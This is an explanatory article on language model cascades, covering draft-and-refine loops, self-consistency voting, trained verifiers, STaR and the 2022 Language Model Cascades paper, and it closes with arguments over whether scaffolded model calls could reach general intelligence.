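# Language model cascades: drafting, critique and refinement as a route to general intelligence

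## Draft-and-refine loops and what is asked of them

A draft-and-refine loop is a program that has a language model write an answer, obtains a criticism or score of that answer, has the model revise it, and repeats until some rule ends the process. It is one kind of language model cascade, a program that calls a language model several times and passes the text of one call into the next. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for a way of writing reasoning methods as probabilistic programs. A much larger claim about such programs is that composing calls this way could take language models to general intelligence.

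Engineers also use the word "cascade" for a system in which a small, fast model answers first and a larger one answers only if the estimated quality of the first answer is too low. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey such systems in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) shares its main title with Dohan's paper but is about this other kind, in which a "deferral rule" determines whether to keep the cheaper model's answer or pay for the next model up. These systems aim to save money on easy questions, whereas a draft-and-refine loop spends extra money on hard ones and is a cascade only in Dohan's sense.

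### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words ("jumps" might be one token, or it might split into "jump" and "s"). Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), most of the probability ought to fall on "Berlin". Ordinary code then picks a token according to those probabilities, which is the step known as sampling, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

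P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because sampling involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one.

Each run through the network is a forward pass. It yields one token, and the amount of computation in it is essentially fixed: the signal goes through the same stack of layers whether the next token finishes a nursery rhyme or settles a hard sum. (The cost does creep up as the text gets longer, because the network relates each token to the earlier ones. The difficulty of the question plays no part.)

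The network can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a window of 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2; newer models take far more. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. The network also keeps no memory of earlier calls, so in a conversation the surrounding program has to send the whole exchange again each time.

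The prompt is whatever the program puts in the context window before the model starts writing. It can hold an instruction or a few worked examples to imitate, and it changes the output without changing the network's weights. Pre-training adjusts those weights over a huge body of text so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that supervised fine-tuning is the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights, but it does not require example answers to copy. The network samples its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable.

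Developers have used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before answering, checking their work and backtracking as they go. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these systems have become mainstream since January 2025, and they generate and compare several answers within a single chain of thought. Much of the checking and revision that an external loop provides can therefore now happen within one model call.

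### One loop, step by step

In an invented word problem, a baker bakes 7 trays of 12 rolls. She sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and 9 more in the afternoon. How many are left?

A first call to the model produces this draft: 7 × 12 = 84, three quarters of 84 is 63, and 63 − 9 = 54, so 54 rolls are left. The multiplication is fine, but the draft treats 63 as the number of rolls remaining at noon when it is the number sold. The program now sends the problem and the draft back with an instruction to look for mistakes, and the second call returns a criticism: 63 rolls went in the morning, so only 21 remained. A third call receives all of this and writes the revision, 84 − 63 = 21 and 21 − 9 = 12. A fourth call finds nothing wrong with 12, and the program stops. In code it comes to a few lines:

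```
draft = model("Solve this.", problem)
repeat at most 4 times:
    critique = model("Find any mistake.", problem, draft)
    if critique is "no mistake": stop
    draft = model("Correct the draft.", problem, draft, critique)
return draft
```

The first call is the drafter, the call that looks for mistakes is the critic, and the call that corrects the draft is the reviser. The "if" line and the cap of four rounds form the stopping rule. The ordinary code around the calls is called the scaffold, or the harness in benchmark reports.

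Here one model fills every role under different prompts, but it doesn't have to. Whatever judges a draft is called a verifier, and it can be a second model trained for the job, a proof checker, a numerical score or a suite of software tests. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a patch for a bug, runs the tests and uses the error messages as criticism to revise the patch. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares the generator and verifier in Rethlas, one of the systems from Liu's group, to a mathematician and a referee.

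The most important property of a verifier is the information it adds. If the model gets no outside information about whether its draft was right, as in the baker's example, the revision is called intrinsic self-correction. At the other extreme is oracle feedback, where a program could compare each draft with the answer key and have the model keep revising until it answered 12. Oracle feedback is available only in experiments, so a gain that depends on it is poor evidence about real use.

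The stopping rule matters because a loop can return a wrong draft if it stops too early, or keep "correcting" a right one if it never stops. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that, besides continuing or stopping, the program should be able to branch into an alternative solution, roll back to an earlier state, or decline to answer. They observe that recovery in existing systems often amounts to just trying again.

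### Why a loop might help

A forward pass runs through a limited number of layers, one after another. A model can carry out a calculation that needs a longer series of dependent steps by writing down intermediate results and running again. A chain of thought does this within one call, so 500 tokens of working add 500 forward passes before the answer. A draft-and-refine loop adds further calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results for a model named s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially with more test-time compute, meaning computation spent while answering. Those results involved no separate critic, so they support using more computation for a response but leave open whether criticism adds any further benefit.

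The text also serves as memory. Once "84" is written down, later passes don't have to work it out again, and a scaffold can store far more text than the context window holds and retrieve the parts each call needs. Cai and colleagues caution that a written trace lets people inspect parts of the process but may not faithfully record the state behind it.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the P versus NP question asks whether a computer could always find those solutions quickly as well. Where this gap exists, a draft-and-refine loop can take advantage of it. If a drafter gets a problem right only one time in twenty, 100 independent drafts have a 99.4% chance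 of including at least one right answer, which a reliable verifier will pick out.

The baker's problem allows a quick check of this sort, which is to add the rolls back up. The 54 left, the 9 sold in the afternoon and the 63 sold in the morning make 126, but the baker baked only 84.

Some work is hard to check. An essay can't be verified by calculation, and a gap in a long proof may be as hard to spot as the proof was to write. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-6 Astra went over a number theory paper for 12 rounds and found no error. OSVerify, his group's dedicated checking system, then found one while running the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one paper, and the comparison comes from the people who built OSVerify, but it suggests that strong general models can be weak at reviewing papers, and that the design of the checking procedure matters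 as well as the model.

### Why it might not

Suppose the critic misreads the baker's problem the same way the drafter did and takes 63 for the number of rolls left at noon. Morning sales would then be 21, and the check adds up: 54 + 9 + 21 = 84. The critic approves the wrong answer, and the loop stops.

This failure is natural when the same model drafts and critiques, since whatever made the misreading probable in the first call is still present in the second. In the literature that Tayal and colleagues survey, self-correction gets worse when the source of the criticism shares the drafter's blind spots. They add that internal feedback cannot identify a fact the model lacks. An outside check avoids this problem, but it is available only where a tool can test the output, and the model may still misidentify the cause of an error that the tool correctly reports.

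Making more attempts doesn't correct a shared mistake either. Self-consistency samples several independent chains of thought and takes the most common answer, which works well against random errors. Cai and colleagues point out that extra sampling can reduce variance without reducing a systematic error. If a model gives the wrong answer 54 in seven samples out of ten and 12 in the rest, a vote among three samples picks 54 about 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it almost always.

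A critic can also object to a right answer. Write p for the chance that a draft is right, d for the chance that the critic flags a wrong draft and r for the chance that the reviser then repairs it. Write f for the chance that the critic flags a right draft and s for the chance that the reviser then spoils it. If the reviser acts only on flagged drafts, accuracy after one round is

p′ = p(1 − fs) + (1 − p)dr

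and the round helps only if (1 − p)dr is larger than pfs. Put in some invented rates: the critic catches half of the wrong drafts and wrongly flags a tenth of the right ones, and the reviser repairs or spoils half of what it gets. A drafter that is right 80% of the time climbs to 81%. A drafter that is right 90% of the time falls to 88%. The same critic helps one and hurts the other, which may be part of the reason why experiments with models revising their own drafts have gone both ways.

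Errors matter more in long tasks because later steps build on earlier ones. Cai and colleagues describe this with an equation from control theory, eₜ₊₁ = Jₜeₜ + εₜ, in which each step multiplies the inherited error by a factor Jₜ and adds new error εₜ. With a constant factor of 1.2, an early error grows about 38-fold in twenty steps; with 0.8, it shrinks to about 1% of its original size. They offer the equation as a way of thinking, not as a measurement of any system. Ideally, a good critic pushes the factor below one, but having a critic in the loop doesn't guarantee this.

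### Two senses of general intelligence

Whether these methods could lead to general intelligence depends on how the term is defined, and researchers disagree about that. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged against rival families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family that measures task performance. One author did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a result. Two senses of general intelligence are enough for judging draft-and-refine loops.

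In the first, general intelligence is competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, and would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They argue for testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as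 if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is unavoidable for a cascade, because the system being judged is the model and the scaffold together.

The second sense comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that even great skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the new situations differ from the old. His formal definition separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it generates. When a training algorithm produces a network that plays a game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the network is only a skill program. Chollet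 also treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to a range of tasks. He considers human intelligence itself specialised, since people are poor at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, for example. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same objection to definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

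A loop can do well by the first sense and badly by the second. Its results may depend on priors, such as task knowledge that engineers write into the prompts and checks, or on experience, such as thousands of scored attempts. Chollet's measure counts both against the loop, while a table of task scores doesn't show either. A loop that solved an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples and a general-purpose prompt would get credit under his measure even if it were slow. The cases, which range from a children's puzzle to AI-run research, should be judged by both standards.

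The loops also have to be judged on three questions. The first is whether they generalise reasoning, so that a model can solve kinds of problem it couldn't solve before, or mostly recover answers that a few more samples would have found anyway. A fair test gives both methods the same number of calls, such as nine calls in a loop against nine independent drafts and a vote. The second is what loops can and can't do, and whether the limit lies wherever reliable verifiers run out. The third is how much computation and time they take compared with human thought. The baker's problem took four calls, while a schoolchild could solve it in a minute with a pencil. On research problems in mathematics, Liu reports successful runs of 44 minutes, 20 hours and about five days.

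## Language Model Cascades (2022): reasoning methods as probabilistic programs

By mid-2022 researchers had several ways to improve a language model's reasoning by having it write more or calling it more than once, each with its own name and diagram. In *Language Model Cascades*, a short position paper for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Dohan and colleagues argued that all of these methods can be described as probabilistic programs whose variables are pieces of text. Seven of the twelve authors had worked on one of the papers whose methods they were redescribing.

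A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions. "Sample" draws a random value from a distribution, and "observe" fixes a variable to a known value. An inference algorithm then works out what the known values imply about the unknown ones. If a program samples whether it rained and then whether the lawn is wet, observing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain.

Dohan and colleagues describe probabilistic programs whose values are strings instead of the usual numbers, with a language model as the distribution over those strings. The question, thought, answer and critique are all random variables. The program can contain loops and branches, so the number of variables can depend on what the model writes.

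### Summing over thoughts

The simplest useful cascade samples a thought T given the question Q, then an answer A given both. A model can reach the same answer through many different thoughts, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) × p(T | Q)

Take the baker again, with 84 rolls, three quarters sold in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, so that 12 are left. Suppose the model only ever has three thoughts about this, with these invented probabilities:

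| Thought | Chance of the thought | Chance it leads to 12 | Chance it leads to 54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 were sold by noon, so 21 remain | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 63 remain at noon | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A quarter of 84 remains, which is 21 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |

Summing over the thoughts gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.515 and the answer 54 a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. Arithmetic slips account for the remaining 0.105. The answer 12 is more probable because two separate thoughts lead to it. However, the most probable single thought is the misreading, so a program that picks that thought and answers from it will return 54.

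No program can sum over every possible string. Dohan and colleagues note that the usual shortcut was to search for the single most probable thought and use it in place of all the others, which fails in the example above. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a better method, self-consistency, which takes a vote among the answers from sampled chains of thought. Each run picks a thought with probability p(T | Q) and then an answer with probability p(A | Q, T), so it produces a given answer with probability p(A | Q). The share of runs that end in 12 therefore estimates its probability, 0.515. In 40 runs, 12 should get about 21 votes and 54 about 15, although 54 would still win by chance roughly one time in six.

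Taking a majority vote over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because its most common answer was usually wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain. In theory this shouldn't help, since probable chains already appear more often in the sample, so the weights count them twice. Weighting by raw probability gave only 59.9% accuracy. Adjusting for chain length raised this to 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities barely differed between chains. Wang and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the model could not distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones well.

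The votes estimate a somewhat sharpened version of the formula's p(A | Q), because the PaLM runs used a temperature of 0.7 and considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The method also needs answers short enough to match, since two sampled essays will almost never be identical.

### Where the thoughts come from

By default, the language models of 2021 tended to answer straight away. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" first. For long addition, the scratchpad held the digits and carries, line by line. After training on sums of up to eight digits, the larger models could do some sums of nine and ten digits, while models trained on bare answers failed at these completely. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised the score of a 137-billion-parameter model with four examples in its prompt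 from 8.8% to 20.1%. But when the task was to predict the output of real Python programs and there were only 374 training problems, scratchpad models scored 5% and models that answered directly scored 10%.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. In one control experiment, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra forward passes but no content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than having the model answer directly, so the gain seems to depend on writing real intermediate steps before the answer.

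Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting are the same program when written as cascades. The program samples a thought and then an answer, and the distributions of both depend on a small set of worked examples. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these examples for scratchpads, whereas Wei and colleagues put them in the prompt for chain-of-thought prompting.

Worked examples take a lot of work to write, but questions with known answers are plentiful. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a few worked examples to get training data from many such questions. The model writes a thought and an answer for each question. The program keeps the thoughts that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats with the improved model. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the right answer as a hint and asks for a thought that leads there.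 It then leaves the hint out of the training example, as though the model had answered without it. Without the hints, the model would get no training examples from the questions it fails, and would stop improving.

Dohan and colleagues read this as a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. The expectation step fills in the missing values using the current model, and the maximisation step refits the model as if those values were real. Here the missing values are the thoughts. In the baker's program, observing the answer 12 rules out the misreading and leaves the first thought with a probability of 0.315 / 0.515, or 61%, and the third with 39%. The maximisation step then trains the model on these thoughts. Drawing thoughts and discarding those that miss the known answer, which is called rejection sampling, is a crude way to sample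 from this posterior, the distribution over thoughts given the known values.

Zelikman and colleagues had described their method as an approximation to a policy gradient, the reinforcement-learning technique of making rewarded outputs more probable. Their account starts from the same sum over thoughts, and in practice both accounts lead to training on the reasoning that reached the right answer. Dohan and colleagues thought their reading had the advantage that the same recipe might tune other cascades with other hidden variables. Both readings share a weakness, because a bad argument passes the filter if it reaches the right answer.

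With STaR, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Later papers also treat thoughts as missing data. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes training a model to sample thoughts directly from the posterior instead of repeatedly guessing and discarding. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies expectation-maximisation to the unstated thoughts behind a text, and *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) derives it again for training on chains of thought. But the best-known reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with reinforcement learning.

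### Splitting the steps and checking them

In a single chain of thought, the answer need not depend on the reasoning. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tries to make it depend on the reasoning by dividing each step between two calls. The selection call receives the question and a list of facts, and selects a few. The inference call receives only those facts and writes what follows from them. It isn't given the question, so it can't skip straight to an answer. Given "emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice", it should produce "emily is afraid of mice", which is added to the list of facts for the next step.

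Across ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model run this way scored almost three times as high as the same model answering directly, and nearly twice as high as it did with a chain of thought. It often beat a 280-billion-parameter model too. When the selection call generated free text, the output often included made-up facts, so Creswell and colleagues had the model score each fact on the list and used the highest-scoring one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, also restricted selection to listed facts. The version in the appendix of *Language Model Cascades* samples the selection as free text, which removes this safeguard against made-up facts. The original ran for a fixed number of steps, and Creswell and colleagues left the question of when to stop for later work. The appendix version queries the model after each step about whether to stop, so the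 length of the reasoning also becomes a random variable.

A verifier enters the framework as one more random variable V, which is 1 if the verifier judges a step valid and 0 if not. The program then observes that every V is 1. For N steps,

p(A | Q, every V = 1) ∝ Σ [ Π p(Tₜ | T₁…Tₜ₋₁, Q) × p(Vₜ = 1 | T₁…Tₜ, Q) ] × p(A | T₁…T_N, Q)

where the product runs over the steps t = 1 to N and the sum over every possible series of thoughts. Each series counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it and how likely the verifier is to pass every step. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

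With N = 1, if the verifier approves either correct reading of the baker's problem 90% of the time and the misreading 30% of the time, the probability of 12 rises from 51.5% to about 70%. If the verifier also tends to misread the problem, approving the misreading 90% of the time and the correct readings only 50%, 54 becomes the most likely answer at 52% and 12 falls to 39%. In both cases the formula correctly computes the probability of each answer given the verifier's approval, but it doesn't test whether that approval is good evidence of a correct answer.

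Trained verifiers predate both the framework and chain-of-thought prompting. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K and fine-tuned models on its solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. On a new problem, the program sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

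Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wide enough search starts to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier beat the reverse, and suggested that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the argument properly. Its training labels may have contributed, since a solution with bad reasoning counted as correct if its final answer was right. Dohan and colleagues define V more strictly, requiring both valid reasoning and a correct answer, but those labels are much harder to obtain.

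Verifiers improved the prospects of small models. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K through fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported passing 80% with small models by training them on a large set of synthetic problems and adding a separately trained verifier. GPT-3.5-turbo had solved the synthetic problems, so part of the gain came from a larger model's knowledge.

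Tools are simpler to include, because the program calls a calculator or web browser as an ordinary function and inserts the result into the text. In the GSM8K experiments, whenever the model wrote a marked-up calculation, the scaffold computed the answer and put it after the equals sign in place of the model's own.

### Why the critique changes nothing

The appendix of *Language Model Cascades* includes a program for self-critique. Stripped of its Python details, it runs like this:

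```
thought  = sample("thought", question)
answer   = sample("answer", question, thought)
critique = sample("critique", question, thought, answer)
return answer
```

The program writes the critique after the answer, so it still returns 54 rolls for the baker, however negative the critique is. In the paper's notation, summing over all the critiques the model might write gives Σ_C p(C | Q, T, A) = 1, so C drops out and p(A | Q) is unchanged. Similarly, in a control experiment by Wei and colleagues, reasoning written after the answer gave no benefit.

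There are two ways to make the critique matter. One is to observe it, keeping only the runs in which the model writes that the solution is correct. Dohan and colleagues suggest this, and it turns the critic into a verifier. The other is to let later text depend on it, which takes two more lines before the program returns its answer:

```
thought = sample("new thought", question, thought, answer, critique)
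answer  = sample("new answer", question, thought)
```

Repeating the critique and these two lines under a stopping rule gives a draft-and-refine loop, of the kind that Self-Refine later made popular. Voting and filtering only redistribute probability among answers that the model might have given on a first attempt. If the right answer turns up once in ten thousand drafts, even a perfect verifier can't select it until it has been drafted. A reviser works from a new prompt containing the old draft and the criticism, which may make the right answer quite likely, but may do the same for a wrong one. Only experiments can show whether criticism shifts the distribution in the right direction, and Dohan and colleagues ran none on this question.

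### Twenty questions

*Language Model Cascades* includes only one experiment, on the game of twenty questions. One copy of LaMDA 137B, a Google dialogue model, played Alice, who knows a concept such as "apple". Another played Bob, who asks yes-or-no questions until he guesses it. The experiment sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts and allowed Bob at most ten questions instead of the usual twenty. The scaffold replaced the concept with the word "concept" wherever it appeared in Alice's answers.

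The paper reports that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but the appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, which is 27.5%, and no whole number out of 40 comes to 29%. The scoring is a bigger problem than this small discrepancy. A conversation counted as a success if the concept appeared anywhere in Bob's question, so when Bob asked whether it was "an abstract concept such as love or happiness", he won the game for "love". The success test printed in the appendix also appears to split Bob's question into single words and look for the concept among them, so it could never match the seven concepts that are longer than one word, such as "phase transition" and "global poverty". If the experiment used that code, Bob could win on only 33 of the concepts.

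The paper doesn't state how many of the 50 conversations about a concept had to succeed for it to count as solved. If one success was enough, Bob would have had a 64% chance of getting credit for a concept even if he had only a 2% chance of guessing it in each conversation. The paper also doesn't compare the cascade with another method. The transcripts do show that one role's mistake can mislead the other. When the concept was "television", Alice agreed that it was a game, and Bob spent several of his remaining turns on board games and cards. The experiment shows that someone can write and run a two-player cascade, but it provides very little evidence about how well cascades reason.

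### What became of the programme

Dohan and colleagues evaluated only rejection sampling, and they named efficient inference over strings as the main technical difficulty. They hoped that a common framework would lead to general-purpose ways of tuning a whole cascade and choosing its prompts, but they did not claim that it would lead to general intelligence. The project page for *Language Model Cascades* offered a code library and mentioned more advanced inference methods, which the paper had not tested. In early 2023, *Iterated Decomposition* listed cascades alongside LangChain, a Python library for chaining model calls, and other tools for the same job.

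Rejection sampling quickly becomes inefficient as chains get longer. If a chain has twenty steps and a verifier passes each one 80% of the time, only about one run in 87 passes every step. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, avoids much of this waste. It extends many partial texts ("particles") in parallel, scores them as they go, drops the poor ones and copies the good ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) cites Dohan's paper among its sources for such programs and provides a library to run them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) continues this work.

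Copying the good particles works only if the program can identify them early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes models that score unfinished solutions overconfidently, so that the population soon consists of copies of one mediocre start. The proposed fix keeps the particles more varied, and it improved a small model's results on competition mathematics. The problem gets worse without a trained scorer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) uses the model's own uncertainty as the score, and warns that one confident passage can commit the search too soon. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that particle filters in one broad class, which it calls myopic, will in some cases almost always miss outcomes that are very likely under the true posterior.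 Inference over strings was still difficult in 2026, though researchers understood the problem far better.

PPDL, a language from IBM and the French institute Inria, is probably the closest to the original vision. It lets developers switch between majority voting, importance sampling (weighting complete runs by their scores) and particle filtering without changing the program that defines the model calls and checks. In *PPDL*, Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) call it the first probabilistic language for such workflows, which seems overstated given the library that Dohan's group had released four years earlier. In their worked example, a model must write a function for the centred hexagonal numbers, and the prompt gives the tenth as 271. Three of five runs produced the same wrong formula, so a majority vote would have chosen it. A score combining a model's rating of each plan with an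 automatic check of the code's style put 99.99% of the weight on the single correct run. Neither check tested the code against the 271 in the prompt, although doing so would have identified the correct run.

Another approach reduces the computation needed for each sample. In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) take one program that a model has written and treat its digits and operators as random variables, using the probabilities the model assigned at those points. Asked to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, a model might write 0 + 2. Redrawing the first digit can give 2 + 2 without another call to the model. This raised accuracy by up to 7% on their tests, but it assumes that the rest of the program doesn't depend on the redrawn token, so it can correct a wrong digit or operator but not a flawed plan.

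The main work on tuning whole cascades doesn't depend on posteriors. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a system in which the developer declares each call's inputs and outputs, and a compiler searches for prompts that improve the whole pipeline's score. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser that is itself a draft-and-refine loop, in which a model writes down what went wrong in a few trials and revises the prompt accordingly. Its developers report that across six tasks it beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. On Chollet's measure, which rewards learning from little experience, the saving in trials counts for more than the extra accuracy, although the loop learns only a prompt for one pipeline.

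## The proposal that composed language models could reach general intelligence

Dohan and colleagues wanted a common notation for reasoning methods, and most engineers who followed them wanted better pipelines. The idea that programs built from language model calls might become generally intelligent gained followers in spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold, took a goal from its user and had GPT-4 break it into subgoals. For each subgoal, it prompted the model for an action, such as a web search, then called the model again to judge whether the action had worked. AutoGPT achieved little of practical use, and it often strayed from its goal or got stuck repeating itself. But several writers on AI safety saw it as a clumsy early version of a system that might reach general intelligence.

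Put together, their case runs roughly like this:

1. A single call to a strong model can carry out a huge variety of small cognitive tasks, given only a description in ordinary language.
2. A scaffold can chain any number of calls, and can supply the memory, tools and goals that a single call lacks.
3. Hard cognitive tasks break down into small tasks of this kind.
4. The scaffold can catch and repair errors often enough to keep long chains on track.
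5. So a good enough model in a good enough scaffold could do most of the cognitive work that people do.

The conclusion is about general intelligence in the sense of broad competence, and says nothing about how efficiently the system learns.

Factored cognition is the premise that hard tasks break down into small ones. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, identifies it as the assumption behind scaffolds that split up a task too hard for one model call. It also underlies HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Long division clearly breaks down this way, but it's much less clear that you can split up learning a new field, or noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

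### A computer that runs on text

One argument for the proposal compares a scaffolded model to a digital computer, part by part.

| Part of a computer | Counterpart in a scaffolded model |
| --- | --- |
| Processor | The language model, which turns one string into another |
| Working memory | The context window |
| Disk | A searchable store of text outside the model |
| Memory controller | The rule for choosing which stored text to retrieve |
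| Device drivers | Connections to tools such as a web browser |
| Program | The scaffold |

The basic operation of this machine is one call to the language model, such as a request to summarise a page. If about 100 tokens count as one operation, GPT-4 performed roughly one operation per second in 2023, with a working memory of about 8,000 tokens. On this view, chain of thought and self-critique are like the low-level instructions of early computing, and programmers have not yet invented the equivalent of higher-level languages.

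The analogy supports the premise about chaining calls. Ordinary language can describe every operation of a universal computer, so in principle the text machine can compute anything that a computer can. But a laptop is universal too, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Unlike a laptop's processor, the text machine accepts "find the weakest step in this argument" as a single instruction, so its prospects depend on how well the model carries out such instructions. The analogy is weaker here. A processor adds two numbers the same way every time, which lets people build many layers of software on top of it. A summary has no single right output, and a model can produce different summaries of the same text even at temperature zero, because of shortcuts used to speed up arithmetic on graphics chips.

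### An executive and a memory

Another argument comes from psychology. Executive function is the group of abilities that people use to direct their own thinking, such as holding on to a goal, noticing that they are stuck, or deciding that a choice deserves more thought. In an ordinary chat the user does this for the model by having the goal, judging the output and trying another prompt if it isn't good enough. A scaffold can do it instead. Episodic memory is the recall of particular past experiences, and a scaffold can provide a form of it by storing past episodes as text and putting the relevant ones back into the context window.

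Advocates expect these two additions to reinforce each other. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. An executive call first identifies which step failed. If the checkout failed, the program retrieves episodes of ordering from similar websites. If the search found nothing, it retrieves episodes in which a hairbrush was called something else. Memory also helps the executive by retrieving the original goal before the agent drifts from it. This is plausible, but unreliable parts can also make each other worse. A wrong diagnosis retrieves the wrong memories, which may then seem to confirm the diagnosis.

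Buckner proposes a related design in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft philosophy paper. He thinks it is a mistake to look for general intelligence in a bare language model, which lacks lasting memories of its own, stable goals and a visual workspace for imagining new situations. He would use the model as the inner speech of a larger system, where it would coordinate separate networks for perception, memory and imagination. He compares this to children learning to tie their shoes by reciting a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme keeps the steps in order, but the child still needs eyes and hands. Much of the system's ability would therefore be outside the language model, whereas AutoGPT relied on the model for nearly everything.

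### Thinking for longer

People's considered answers are often better than their snap judgements, but they frequently act on the snap judgement because time is short. A model's thinking time is cheap. A model trained only to imitate human writing should level off somewhere around human quality in its immediate answers, so if reflection improves on those, its considered answers might be better than human ones. (They might also go no further than a group of people working slowly and carefully.)

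The improved answers could become training data. The next model would learn to give immediately the answers its predecessor reached only after reflection, and could then reach better ones by reflecting on those. A very rough estimate from 2023 put the cost of each such upgrade between $100 million and $100 billion, but how much each would improve the model was largely unknown. Developers now routinely train models on their own reasoning, though usually on problems with checkable answers.

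The argument's originator distinguished performance that improves with more thinking time from performance that keeps improving without limit as thinking time increases. Language models already showed the first in 2023. He thought that humanity as a whole probably shows the second and that the models of the time probably didn't.

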